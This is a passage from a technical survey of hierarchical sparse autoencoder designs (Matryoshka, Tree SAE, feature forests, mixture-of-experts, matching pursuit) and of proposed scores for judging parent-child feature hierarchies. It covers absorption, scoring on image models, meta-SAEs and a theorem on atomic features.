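The bird example suggests a reason. If the dictionary contains the absorbed chicken vector $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, its dot product with a chicken is 1.41, while the bird vector's is 1. Matching pursuit therefore picks the chicken latent first, which leaves no residual, so the bird latent doesn't fire on the chicken. The algorithm separates parent from child only if the dictionary already contains their separate directions. When two steps are allowed, the absorbed dictionary and the faithful one both reconstruct perfectly, so the loss doesn't favour the faithful one. When the number of steps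 is tight, the loss favours absorption. The synthetic test shows that training can find the right directions in a clean setting, but not that it will do so in a language model.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives a second explanation. The benchmark has thousands of known synthetic features that overlap in superposition and form hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit exploits the noise from overlapping features, which improves its reconstruction without helping it learn the true features. Its good reconstruction scores on vision models are therefore weak evidence that its latents are better.

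Matching pursuit also makes a hierarchy harder to find afterwards. When Grandien and colleagues built graphs from latents that fire together, the graph for matching pursuit was usually empty. Once the algorithm has picked one latent, there is little left for latents with similar directions to explain, so a parent and child may rarely fire on the same input.

### A small autoencoder inside each parent

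Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy into the network itself. Their design resembles a mixture of experts, an architecture that runs only the parts relevant to each input. Every top-level latent, such as "dog", has its own small SAE for more specific concepts, such as breeds. The reconstruction is

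$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, S_j(V_j\, x) \Big)$$

$K$ is the set of the 32 most active top-level latents, $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, and $d_j$ is its decoder vector. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the input to four or eight numbers, $S_j$ is the small SAE, and $U_j$ converts its output back to full size. Each small SAE can activate only one of its latents at a time. A corgi is therefore represented as the dog vector plus a correction for corgis, and the corgi latent can't fire unless the dog latent does.

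Training minimizes the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the top level's reconstruction alone. The second term encourages the dog latent to represent dogs as well as switch on the breed latents. Two smaller penalties discourage redundant latents and weak activations.

The extra level adds very little compute. For Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, encoding a top level of 16,384 latents takes about 38 million multiplications. The 32 active small SAEs add about 0.6 million, or under 2%, even though the dictionary has 262,144 specific latents. Muchane and colleagues report that one version matched the reconstruction of an ordinary SAE that needed four times the compute.

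Absorption was lower than in ordinary SAEs and grew more slowly with dictionary size. The latents were also less tied to particular languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. The English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight, compared with 3.1 in an ordinary SAE, and the French and Spanish versions shared 5.1, compared with 4.4.

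Allowing only one active child per parent works well for dog breeds, because a dog is rarely both a corgi and a greyhound. It works less well when a parent's children can occur together. For a corgi puppy, the SAE would need a latent for that combination or would have to leave out either "corgi" or "puppy". Absorption can still happen at the top level, where one latent can represent chickens in full while the bird latent stays off.

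### A forest of separate dictionaries

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat splitting as a source of information about the hierarchy. They train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each has to reconstruct the input alone, and latents in one dictionary have parents in the next smaller one. If $f_i(x)$ is a latent's activation times its decoder vector, and $C_p$ is the set of children of latent $p$, an extra loss term makes each parent resemble the sum of its children:

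$$\Big\lVert f_p(x) - \sum_{c \in C_p} f_c(x) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

This term has a weight of only 0.01. Training also randomly replaces some latents with the sum of their children, so reconstruction has to work with either. Every 5,000 steps, each latent moves to the parent with the most similar encoder vector, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which have no parent.

Unlike in the mixture-of-experts design, a child latent here can contain the whole of $p + c$ instead of only its difference from the parent, because the chicken latent's dictionary has to reconstruct chickens without the bird latent in the smaller one. The extra loss for a chicken is 2 if the parent stays off and 1 if it contributes $p$. This loss term therefore encourages the parent to fire, but it also pulls the parent towards its children, much as hedging does. Luo and colleagues found that giving the term too large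 a weight harmed reconstruction.

Their baseline was four separately trained SAEs, with links added afterwards by the same similarity rule. On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 50, average activation coverage rose from the baseline's 0.66 to 0.77. They also predicted that a parent would be active whenever any of its children was, and the number of wrong predictions fell from 36.1 to 21.3. That number was 29.7 without the extra loss term and 22.2 without the random swaps, so the loss term accounted for most of the improvement.

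In the largest dictionary, absorption fell from 0.156 to 0.078, while the variance explained barely changed. These figures come from the version of the absorption score that includes partial absorption, and from a smaller dictionary than the one Bussmann and colleagues used, so they don't show which design prevents absorption better. The smallest dictionary had very little absorption with either method.

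Even in the forest, a child feature on Gemma fired without its parent 23% of the time. On a layer of Qwen3-4B, coverage was only 0.35, up from 0.31. Luo and colleagues aren't sure whether the mismatches come from their method or from activations that have no hierarchy. Training takes somewhat longer than training the same four SAEs separately, and researchers have to fix the number of levels in advance.

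### A tree with gates

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE keeps everything in one dictionary but divides its latents into levels. Each latent has either a parent at an earlier level or no parent, in which case it hangs from an imaginary root. If $f_i$ is what the encoder calculates for latent $i$, its final activation is

$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if its parent is the root} \\ f_i & \text{if its parent is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

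A chicken latent under the bird latent can't absorb the bird direction, because switching off "bird" would also switch off "chicken". It could do so only if it were elsewhere in the tree, such as directly under the root.

Because the gate makes perfect coverage automatic, the training loss has to supply the meaning. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the latents up to each level must reconstruct the input without the later ones:

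$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the contribution of level $t$ alone. Cao and colleagues argue mathematically that this loss makes the parent's decoder vector point partly along the child's concept, which is their reconstruction condition. The ordinary loss allows the parent to be irrelevant to the child. The argument considers one parent, one child and one concept. It doesn't fully carry over to real dictionaries, as the time latent with a political child shows.

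Gates also mean that a child of a parent that rarely fires gets little training and may die, so the algorithm regularly reassigns dead children. It adds up the training loss on the inputs where each parent is active, then assigns the dead children one at a time to the parent with the most loss per child, counting the one being placed. For example, if two parents have losses of 9 and 4 and there are three children to place, the first parent gets the first child, and also the second, because 9/2 is more than 4. The second parent gets the third child, because 9/3 is less than 4. Halfway through training, any children that are still dead move to the root, where they can fire freely.

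In one test, reassignment reduced the share of dead latents to nearly zero at every level, whereas 8% remained dead at one level without it. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead latents as a limitation, probably because this test used an additional loss to revive latents at every level, while their main experiments used it only at the first. Using it only at the first level improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

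On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs. They had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs with about 6,000 latents, but not with 49,000. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not copies of one another. Tree SAEs also produced the most parent-child pairs that met both of Cao and colleagues' conditions, which is less surprising because the gate enforces one condition and the loss encourages the other.

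### Choosing a design

The best choice depends on whether a project needs reliable general latents, explicit links between latents, or accurate reconstruction.

| Purpose | First design to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting or removing a general concept | Matryoshka SAE, with somewhat less weight on the inner levels | Whether the general latent's decoder vector also contains common children |
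| Exploring how a general concept divides into specific ones | Tree SAE | Whether each parent contributes to its child's direction, since coverage is automatic |
| Comparing complete descriptions at several levels of detail | Feature forest | Coverage on the model in question, which varied widely |
| Learning very many specific latents with limited compute | Mixture-of-experts SAE | Whether a parent's children can occur together |
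| Reconstructing activations accurately with few latents | Matching pursuit | Whether the latents match known features |
| Reconstructing CLIP's vectors when sparsity matters less | SAE with nested sparsity levels | How many latents are active on a typical input |

For most work on language models, the Matryoshka SAE is the safest starting point. It has a large advantage on absorption, which Cao and colleagues confirmed on a second model even though they were proposing a competing design. It also doesn't require researchers to decide which latents belong together. A Tree SAE is worth its added complexity when the goal is to study the links between features.

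Researchers who use any of these designs should also train an ordinary SAE on the same activations, with the same number of latents and the same L0. The published figures come from different models, layers and dictionary sizes, so only this comparison can show how much the hierarchical design helps. The test concepts should include some frequent children of each parent, because frequent children cause the largest gaps in the parent latent's firing under absorption, and hedging mixes more of their features into the parent latent.

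## Scoring a hierarchy of features

Existing benchmarks measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations and how much absorption it has, but not whether the links between its general and specific latents make sense as a whole. Papers on hierarchical SAEs have mostly relied on hand-picked examples and their own measures. Grandien and colleagues proposed seven requirements for a hierarchy of parent and child latents, each with a score that needs no human labels. They used these scores to compare six types of SAE trained on image models.

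### From latents to a graph

Most SAEs don't record which latent is the parent of which, so researchers have to infer the links from when the latents fire. Grandien and colleagues borrowed a method from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, who used SAE latents to explain the outputs of CLIP. If $a_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$, the method calculates

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{x:\; i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} a_j(x)}{\sum_{x:\; j \text{ active}} a_j(x)}$$

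This is activation coverage, except that inputs count for more when the supposed child $j$ fires strongly. Latent $i$ becomes a parent of $j$ if $C_{ij}$ reaches a threshold. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose 0.75 by inspection, as the lowest value that avoided spurious children. Grandien and colleagues used 0.9 and built their graphs in five steps:

1. Discard latents that fire on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images set aside for this purpose, because their conditional probabilities are unreliable.
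2. Link every pair that reaches the threshold. A latent may have several parents.
3. Keep only top-level latents with at least five descendants, together with those descendants. Smaller groups are usually noise.
4. Remove any latent whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary, since such latents tend to be active almost all the time and have no clear meaning.
5. Delete direct links that a longer path makes redundant. If bird leads to chicken and chicken leads to rooster, the link from bird to rooster goes.

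The method can link things that merely appear together. If most photographs of cows also show a field, "field" can become a parent of "cow". Wittenmayer and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing latents on small patches of each image, where a cow and the grass beside it are mostly separate. Grandien and colleagues used whole-image vectors for two of their three image models, so those graphs are more prone to this error.

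### Interpretability, abstractness and sibling similarity

The first requirement is that each latent stands for an understandable concept. Grandien and colleagues approximate this with a *monosemanticity score*, which is high if the images that activate a latent resemble one another:

$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_f(x_i)\, \tilde{a}_f(x_j)\, \mathrm{sim}\big(e(x_i), e(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_f(x_i)\, \tilde{a}_f(x_j)}$$

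Here $\tilde{a}_f$ is the latent's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $e(x)$ is the image model's vector for image $x$ (its *embedding*), and sim is cosine similarity.

The second requirement, *hierarchical abstractness*, is that a parent be more general than its child. A general concept covers more varied images, so its monosemanticity score should be lower:

$$s_{ha}(p, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_m(p) < s_m(c) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

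Averaged over all links, this would be about 0.5 if parents and children were assigned at random.

A meaningless mixture of concepts can also pass this test. When each embedding is scaled to length one, the monosemanticity score equals the squared length of their weighted average. Suppose one latent fires only on chickens and another only on lorries, each scores 0.8, and their average embeddings are at right angles. A third latent that fires equally on chickens and lorries scores only 0.4, so it counts as a more abstract parent of the other two.

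*Sibling similarity*, the third requirement, helps to catch such cases. For each child, Grandien and colleagues average the embeddings of the 20 images that activate it most, weighted by activation, to get $\bar{e}_c$. A parent with $n$ children then scores

$$s_{ss}(p) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}\big(\bar{e}_{c_i}, \bar{e}_{c_j}\big)$$

For the children "chicken" and "lorry", the score is 0. With real embeddings, the score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the average similarity between two latents of an ordinary SAE is 0.61 on CLIP but only 0.03 on DINOv2, the vision model trained without labels or captions.

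### Four scores for how parents and children fire

The other four requirements concern activations on individual inputs. When a child is active, its parent should be active too (*activation implication*), usually at least as strongly (*activation dominance*). When a parent is active, one of its children often should be as well (*frequent refinement*), since most birds in photographs are of some particular kind. The parent's activation should also rise with that of its most active child (*conditional correlation*).

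Here are invented activations for a bird latent and two children on ten photographs.

| Photograph | Bird | Chicken | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both children, chicken and owl, pass the threshold for a link to bird. The chicken latent's activations add up to 20, of which 19 fall on photographs where the bird latent is also active, so $C$ is 0.95. For owl, $C$ is 1. In the opposite direction, the bird latent's activations add up to 48, of which only 26 fall on photographs where the chicken latent is active. That gives a score of 0.54, so chicken doesn't become a parent of bird.

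| Requirement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | $s_{ai} = P(p \text{ active} \mid c \text{ active})$ | Chicken 4/5, owl 2/2; average 0.90 |
| Activation dominance | $s_{ad} = P(a_p \ge a_c \mid p \text{ and } c \text{ active})$ | Chicken 3/4, owl 1/2; average 0.63 |
| Frequent refinement | $s_{rf} = P(\text{any child active} \mid p \text{ active})$ | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Conditional correlation | $s_{cc} = \rho\,(a_p,\, \max_c a_c)$, where any child is active | −0.25 |

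The symbol $\rho$ stands for Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. Seven photographs have an active child. From the weakest child to the strongest, they are numbers 7, 8, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the bird latent's activations on them rank 1, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 70, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 70}{7\,(7^2 - 1)} = -0.25$$

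Without photograph 7, the correlation would be −1, because the bird latent's activation falls every time the strongest child's rises. On photograph 7, the bird latent fails to activate on a faint chicken, and this failure raises the correlation. The score therefore mixes two problems, parents that switch off and parents that weaken, and is best read together with activation implication.

### Six types of SAE on three image models

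Grandien and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE, four of the hierarchical designs from the previous section, and a fifth that divides its latents into fixed groups with different sparsity penalties. Each had about 6,144 latents. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used embeddings and scored the hierarchies on 500,000 images not used in training or graph-building. For Gemma 4 E2B, a small multimodal language model, they used the activations for 280 patches of each image and scored the hierarchies on 70,000 images.

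The mixture-of-experts SAE has built-in links, so its graph always contains every latent. The other graphs come from the five steps above. The numbers are averages over three training runs.

| SAE type | Latents in graph, CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 | CLIP latents below the second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 833 | 855 | 80 |
| Grouped penalties | 974 | 465 | 1,096 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries (Matryoshka) | 1,012 | 428 | 639 | 2 |
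| Nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,976 | 2,904 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 245 | 0 |
| Mixture of experts | 6,137 | 6,137 | 6,137 | 0 |

Most hierarchies had essentially two levels, parents and their children. Only the SAE with nested sparsity levels had many latents at deeper levels, with an average maximum depth of 5.7 on CLIP.

The ordinary SAE was a surprisingly strong baseline. About a third of its latents formed a hierarchy on CLIP, with good scores for abstractness and sibling similarity. Its weakness was that parents often fired without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent. Grouped penalties brought no meaningful improvement.

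Nested dictionaries improved the co-activation scores, but the linked latents were mostly abstract, and children were no more specific than their parents. Nested sparsity levels generally did better. They encouraged absorption in the earlier bird example, but there the first level allowed only one active latent. Here the smallest level allowed 64 and the largest allowed all 6,144, so there was much less pressure during training to leave a parent off.

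Monosemanticity rose between the first and second levels but hardly changed below that, so the deeper latents were not clearly more specific. For about 1,700 of the 3,341 latents on CLIP, the closest sibling was active on more than half of the inputs where either of the two was active. Many of these latents may be near-duplicates, which would raise the sibling similarity score.

The mixture-of-experts SAE shows why good co-activation scores are not enough. Its structure makes parents and children fire together, so it scores well on implication and refinement regardless of what the latents mean. It scored close to random on monosemanticity and close to 0 on abstractness. One parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to it, and the images that most activated one of those children had nothing obvious in common.

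This doesn't refute Muchane and colleagues' report of meaningful hierarchies from the same design in language models. Their SAE activated only 0.2% of its parents at a time. Grandien and colleagues' SAE activated 32 of its 361 parents per image, so the average parent was active on about 9% of images. Children of such broad parents have much less in common, so the small size of this SAE may partly explain the hierarchy's poor content.

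### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues call ordinary absorption "hard" to distinguish it from *soft absorption*, in which parent and child are both active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Chanin and colleagues had already seen parents fire too weakly in synthetic tests, and the new scores test for the same problem in real SAEs.

The bird example shows how it can arise. Suppose the activations for a chicken are $p + s\,c$ instead of $p + c$, where $s$ varies from photograph to photograph. A faithful dictionary gives the bird latent an activation of 1 every time. But if the chicken latent's vector is $c + 0.5\,p$ (ignoring the usual rule that vectors have length one), the chicken latent supplies $0.5\,s\,p$, so the bird latent's activation is $1 - 0.5\,s$.

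| $s$ | Bird latent, faithful dictionary | Bird latent, soft absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows hard absorption. In the first three rows, each dictionary reconstructs the input perfectly with two active latents, so limiting the number of active latents during training does not favor the faithful dictionary. Nesting the dictionaries discourages the problem only if some inner dictionary contains the parent without the child.

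On CLIP and DINOv2, the average conditional correlation was positive for every SAE type with a graph, but each type also had a substantial number of parents with negative correlations. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. The mixture-of-experts SAE rules out inactive parents, but its parent and child strengths were still poorly correlated. Grandien and colleagues suggest that fixing both forms of absorption may require rethinking sparsity constraints, and that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser one without a consistent hierarchy.

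A sound hierarchy can still have a negative correlation or low dominance. In one of the paper's hierarchies, chickens divide into roosters, hens and eggs, and a model can reasonably have stronger evidence that something is an egg than that the egg is a chicken's. Treating activations as strength of evidence is also a problem, because an SAE's activations measure how much of each direction the reconstruction needs. In the earlier example where the network's direction for chickens is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, a faithful dictionary activates bird at 0.6 and chicken at 0.8, so dominance is 0 even though nothing is wrong with the hierarchy.

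### A pool with a billiard table

One of the hierarchies learned from CLIP has a parent called "pool", whose children include swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, where these things share a word. The grouping would count as an error if the graph were compared with a sensible taxonomy, but it may well accurately describe how CLIP organizes images.

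The example shows that the scores are circular, because they rely on embeddings from the model under study. If CLIP places billiard tables near swimming pools, sibling similarity will count them as related. Scoring the same graph with DINOv2's embeddings would be a simple way to find groups based only on language.

Embeddings reflect human categories to some extent. When Grandien and colleagues applied the scores to the ImageNet tree, using the class labels as activations, they got 0.94 for abstractness and 0.86 for sibling similarity. This shows that a good hierarchy scores well, but it doesn't show whether a bad one would score badly. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses the tree more directly. One score estimates the level of abstraction a latent may capture, and another measures how well the latent captures the category at that level.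 This avoids the circularity but works only for concepts in the tree.

Wittenmayer and colleagues had people rate 990 parent-child pairs from their own graph, and most were rated "mostly" or "fully" related. Being related is a weak requirement, since cow and field are related too. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to judge the direction of 1,000 links from example images. It found no consistent concept in at least one latent of 273 pairs and no clear direction in another 351. Its judgment matched the graph for 300 of the remaining 376. The reported accuracy of 80% applies only to those 376, and the 300 matches are 30% of all the links. The instructions to GPT-5.5 also counted a tail as a child of "dog", which mixes parts with kinds.

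### How the graph affects the scores

The threshold of 0.9 nearly guarantees a high score for activation implication, so that score is little evidence of the SAE's quality. The threshold also hides the worst absorption, because a parent that never fires with its child gets no link, and the failure doesn't affect any score. In 31 SAEs trained on a language model, Zhang and colleagues counted 7,067 latents that had absorbed a first-letter latent, and none lay inside the latent it had absorbed from. Such latents would probably be missing from a graph built on co-activation. The number of latents in the graph should therefore appear beside the scores, and a test with known parents, such as the first-letter test, is still needed.

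The comparison between SAE types changed little when Grandien and colleagues varied the threshold, left out the pruning steps, or linked latents by masked cosine similarity. Pruning did raise some scores, mainly for the ordinary SAE and the one with grouped penalties.

Masked cosine similarity also produced a graph of 504 latents for matching pursuit on CLIP, where the usual method had found none. The graph's activation dominance was 0.94, which is excellent in isolation, but its implication score was 0.12 and its abstractness 0.03. This means that parents rarely fired with their children and were almost never more general than them. No single score is therefore enough to judge a hierarchy, and scores are comparable only between graphs built in the same way.

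All of these results come from images. The trends were similar across the three image models, which suggests that the training method matters more than the model, but results on text could still differ. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge, from examples, whether two latents from their feature forest were a valid parent and child, and the forest scored higher than links added after training. Nobody has tested all six designs on text with all seven scores, so the image results don't justify abandoning nested dictionaries in language models, where their low absorption is well established.

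### Exploring concepts and steering a model

The first three scores matter most for exploring what a model represents. A user who opens "bird" wants to find recognizable kinds of bird, and a bird latent that is sometimes weak does little harm. Wittenmayer and colleagues found that the links also help with naming latents. A latent for baked potatoes got the label "Inspiron" from its decoder vector alone, because that vector held only what its parent, "potatoes", left out. Adding the parent's vector gave a sensible label.

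For steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its latents), the co-activation scores matter most once the concept and its parent are known to make sense. Hard absorption leaves gaps in these edits, as it did with first letters. Soft absorption causes a subtler failure. In the table row where $s = 1.6$, switching off the bird latent removes only 0.2 of the bird direction and leaves 0.8 in the chicken latent. Switching off the child latents as well would fix this if the graph lists them all.

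Grandien and colleagues advise checking the scores in order, because a link is worth scoring only if both latents mean something, and co-activation only if the link makes sense. None of the seven scores involves changing the model, so steering needs a separate test. *HiPACE* reports such a test on language models. Pushing activations along the shared direction of a family such as fruit made the parent category's words more likely, pushing them the opposite way made those words less likely, and random directions had no such effect.

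## Deciding whether a feature is a combination of others

"Blue square" counts as a child of "blue" under activation coverage. But a "blue square" latent may exist only because it lowers the SAE's training loss, and may represent nothing beyond blue and square. In that case, a list of the network's features should include "blue" and "square" but not "blue square".

### Why training favours "blue square"

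*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with coloured shapes much like Thorpe's. For three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents, one per colour or shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents, one per colour-shape pair, needs only one. If the directions for blue and square have length one and are at right angles, the joint latent also lowers total activation from 2 to 1.41. This is the same saving as in absorption, although here neither feature implies the other.

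Merging features is worthwhile only if the dictionary has latents to spare. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times the total activation. A new latent for a feature the dictionary lacks removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. A new latent for "blue square" lowers the loss by only 0.1 × (2 − 1.41), or about 0.06, so it is the better choice only if blue squares are more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature. As a dictionary grows, the features it still lacks become rarer, and adding latents for combinations becomes more worthwhile. This fits the results of Leask and colleagues, who moved latents between SAEs of different sizes. Some latents in the larger SAEs carried new information, while others resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once.

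In toy-model experiments that Leask and colleagues cite, SAEs learned combinations of features. A tiny network stored four features in two dimensions, with $x_1$ opposite $x_2$ and $y_1$ opposite $y_2$. When every input contained one $x$ and one $y$, the SAEs mostly learned sums of the two, such as $x_2 + y_1$. When three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs found the original features more often, but still not reliably.

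It is debatable whether the diagonals are a mistake. If the strengths of $x$ and $y$ vary independently between 0 and 1, the activations fill a square and don't show which axes the experimenters intended. The average total activation is 1 for latents along the original axes and 0.94 for latents along the diagonals, so the penalty slightly favours the diagonals. When features always occur in pairs, training does little to make an SAE treat the members of a pair as the basic units.

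### An autoencoder for decoder vectors

To look for combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. They call it a *meta-SAE*. It approximates the decoder vector $d_i$ of each original latent as

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j m_{ij}\, e_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $e_j$ is the direction of a *meta-latent*, and only a few of the weights $m_{ij}$ are above zero. The training data contained no text, just the 49,152 decoder vectors of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them per vector.

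| Original latent | Some of its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. To test whether the decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents for one original latent and asked which of five original latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. But the four wrong answers were random latents, so recognizing the general topic was often sufficient to pick the right one.

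Many meta-latents also pointed in nearly the same directions as latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size, and retraining just the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often composed of latents that smaller SAEs find, rather than being atomic. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

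### What a decomposition leaves open

The results show that decoder vectors have shared components. They don't show that the network treats Einstein as a bundle of separate properties.

One reason is that the parts leave nearly half of the variance of the decoder vectors unexplained, and some of that may be specific to each latent. "Scientist", "famous", "German" and "capital E" also describe the Nobel-winning chemist Manfred Eigen, so something else has to distinguish him from Einstein. By contrast, "blue square" needn't contain anything beyond "blue" and "square".

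A decoder vector also can't show when a latent fires. Let $b$ and $s$ be the directions for blue and square, and let a latent have the decoder vector $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and the encoder vector $b+s$. The encoder gives 2 for a blue square and 1 for any other blue thing or square. With a threshold of 1.5, the latent fires only on blue squares, but with a threshold of 0.5, it fires on everything that is blue or square, so it has two meanings instead of representing a combination. A meta-SAE would decompose both latents in the same way, and it would do the same for a child latent that has absorbed its parent.

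| Latent | Fires when | Decoder vector contains | Can the parts occur separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination ("blue square") | All parts are present | Blue and square | Yes |
| Latent with several meanings ("blue or square") | Any part is present | Blue and square | Yes |
| Child after absorption ("chicken") | The child is present | Bird and what distinguishes chickens | Only the parent can |

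Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used decomposability as a training signal. He trained an SAE for GPT-2 Large together with a meta-SAE, and penalized each decoder vector $d_i$ according to how well the meta-SAE's reconstruction $\hat d_i$ matched it:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is close to 1 for vectors that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily and close to 0 for the rest. With the best settings, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5%. A standard score for how well a description predicts a latent's activity rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE, so the typical improvement was small.

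Most of the published examples involve ambiguous words. An ordinary latent for "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", while the new SAE had a separate latent for each sense. This is an improvement, but separating the meanings of an ambiguous latent does not break a combination into its parts. The strongest penalty backfired, increasing correlated firing and making reconstruction much worse. Levinson suggests that it forced vectors apart even where there was good reason for them to be similar, and he accepts that "Einstein" may warrant its own latent.

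A latent's usefulness doesn't guarantee that every detail of its decoder vector is meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE whose decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting values edited the model's behaviour about as well as a fully trained one. The interpretable meta-latents still reflect something learned in training, because random vectors have no German component to discover.

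A direct test is to remove the supposed part and see whether the model's behavior changes. Chanin and colleagues did this for spelling. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, the latent no longer affected the answer. For Einstein, one could remove the German component and check whether the model becomes less likely to name Germany as his birthplace while still calling him a physicist.

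### A theorem about atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that atomic features must exist if the linear representation hypothesis holds in an exact form. They assume that the representation of any input $x$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Each $a_i$ is the fixed direction of one atomic feature, and $z_i(x) \ge 0$ is its strength on input $x$. At most $K$ of the $M$ features are active on any input. The directions must be distinct enough that $f(x)$ determines which features are active and how strongly. Every set of $K$ features must be active together on some inputs where no other features are active. Across those inputs, their strengths must vary enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting values of $f(x)$.

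Peng and colleagues prove that the atomic features are then the only efficient description. Any dictionary that reproduces $f$ exactly, and whose directions are also distinct enough, must sometimes use at least $K$ entries at a time. If it has fewer than $M$ entries, it must sometimes use at least $2K$. If it has $M$ entries and never uses more than $K$ at a time, it consists of the same atomic features, though possibly in a different order.

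The first part of the proof works as follows when $K = 2$. Inputs that contain only blue and square, in all proportions, span a plane. A rival dictionary has a finite number of pairs of latents, so some pair must span that plane. Another pair must span the plane of blue and circle. The two planes meet in a line, the direction of blue, and the rival dictionary must have a latent on that line to span both.

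The example of the word "sidewalktree" shows why a smaller vocabulary doesn't help. Someone who has this word but not "tree" can describe a lone tree only by adding a word such as "nosidewalk". The vocabulary then has two entries, as many as it would with "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing the tree takes two words instead of one.

Leask and colleagues' dictionary of nine coloured shapes uses one latent for each object, where separate colour and shape features would need two. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because their example doesn't satisfy the assumption about rich inputs. No object in it is both red and blue, or both a circle and a square. If blue and square also have fixed strengths, a single vector can represent a blue square perfectly. This fails if an input can be strongly blue but only faintly square. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about what the inputs to a real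 network are like.

### Assumptions that real text may break

Some combinations of text features can't occur. A word can't start with both E and R. Every chicken is a bird, so no input can have the features "chicken" and "frog" without "bird". Every pair of parent and child features therefore violates the assumption about rich inputs, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to the hierarchies that most interest researchers.

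Peng and colleagues treat parents and children separately, and they show that the directions are then no longer unique. If a child $c$ occurs only with its parent $p$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

The right-hand side has the same features active on the same inputs, but a different direction for the child. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chicken direction loses half a unit of bird, and the bird latent fires more strongly to compensate. Both versions are equally exact and sparse. So even in this idealised theory, we can't tell from a child's decoder vector how much of the parent belongs to it, because only the pattern of firing is fixed.

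A negative $\lambda$ would put part of the parent into the child, as in soft absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by allowing children to be more active than their parents. A negative $\lambda$ would then require the parent's activation to drop below zero on some inputs. This argument fails if a network's children are never much more active than their parents.

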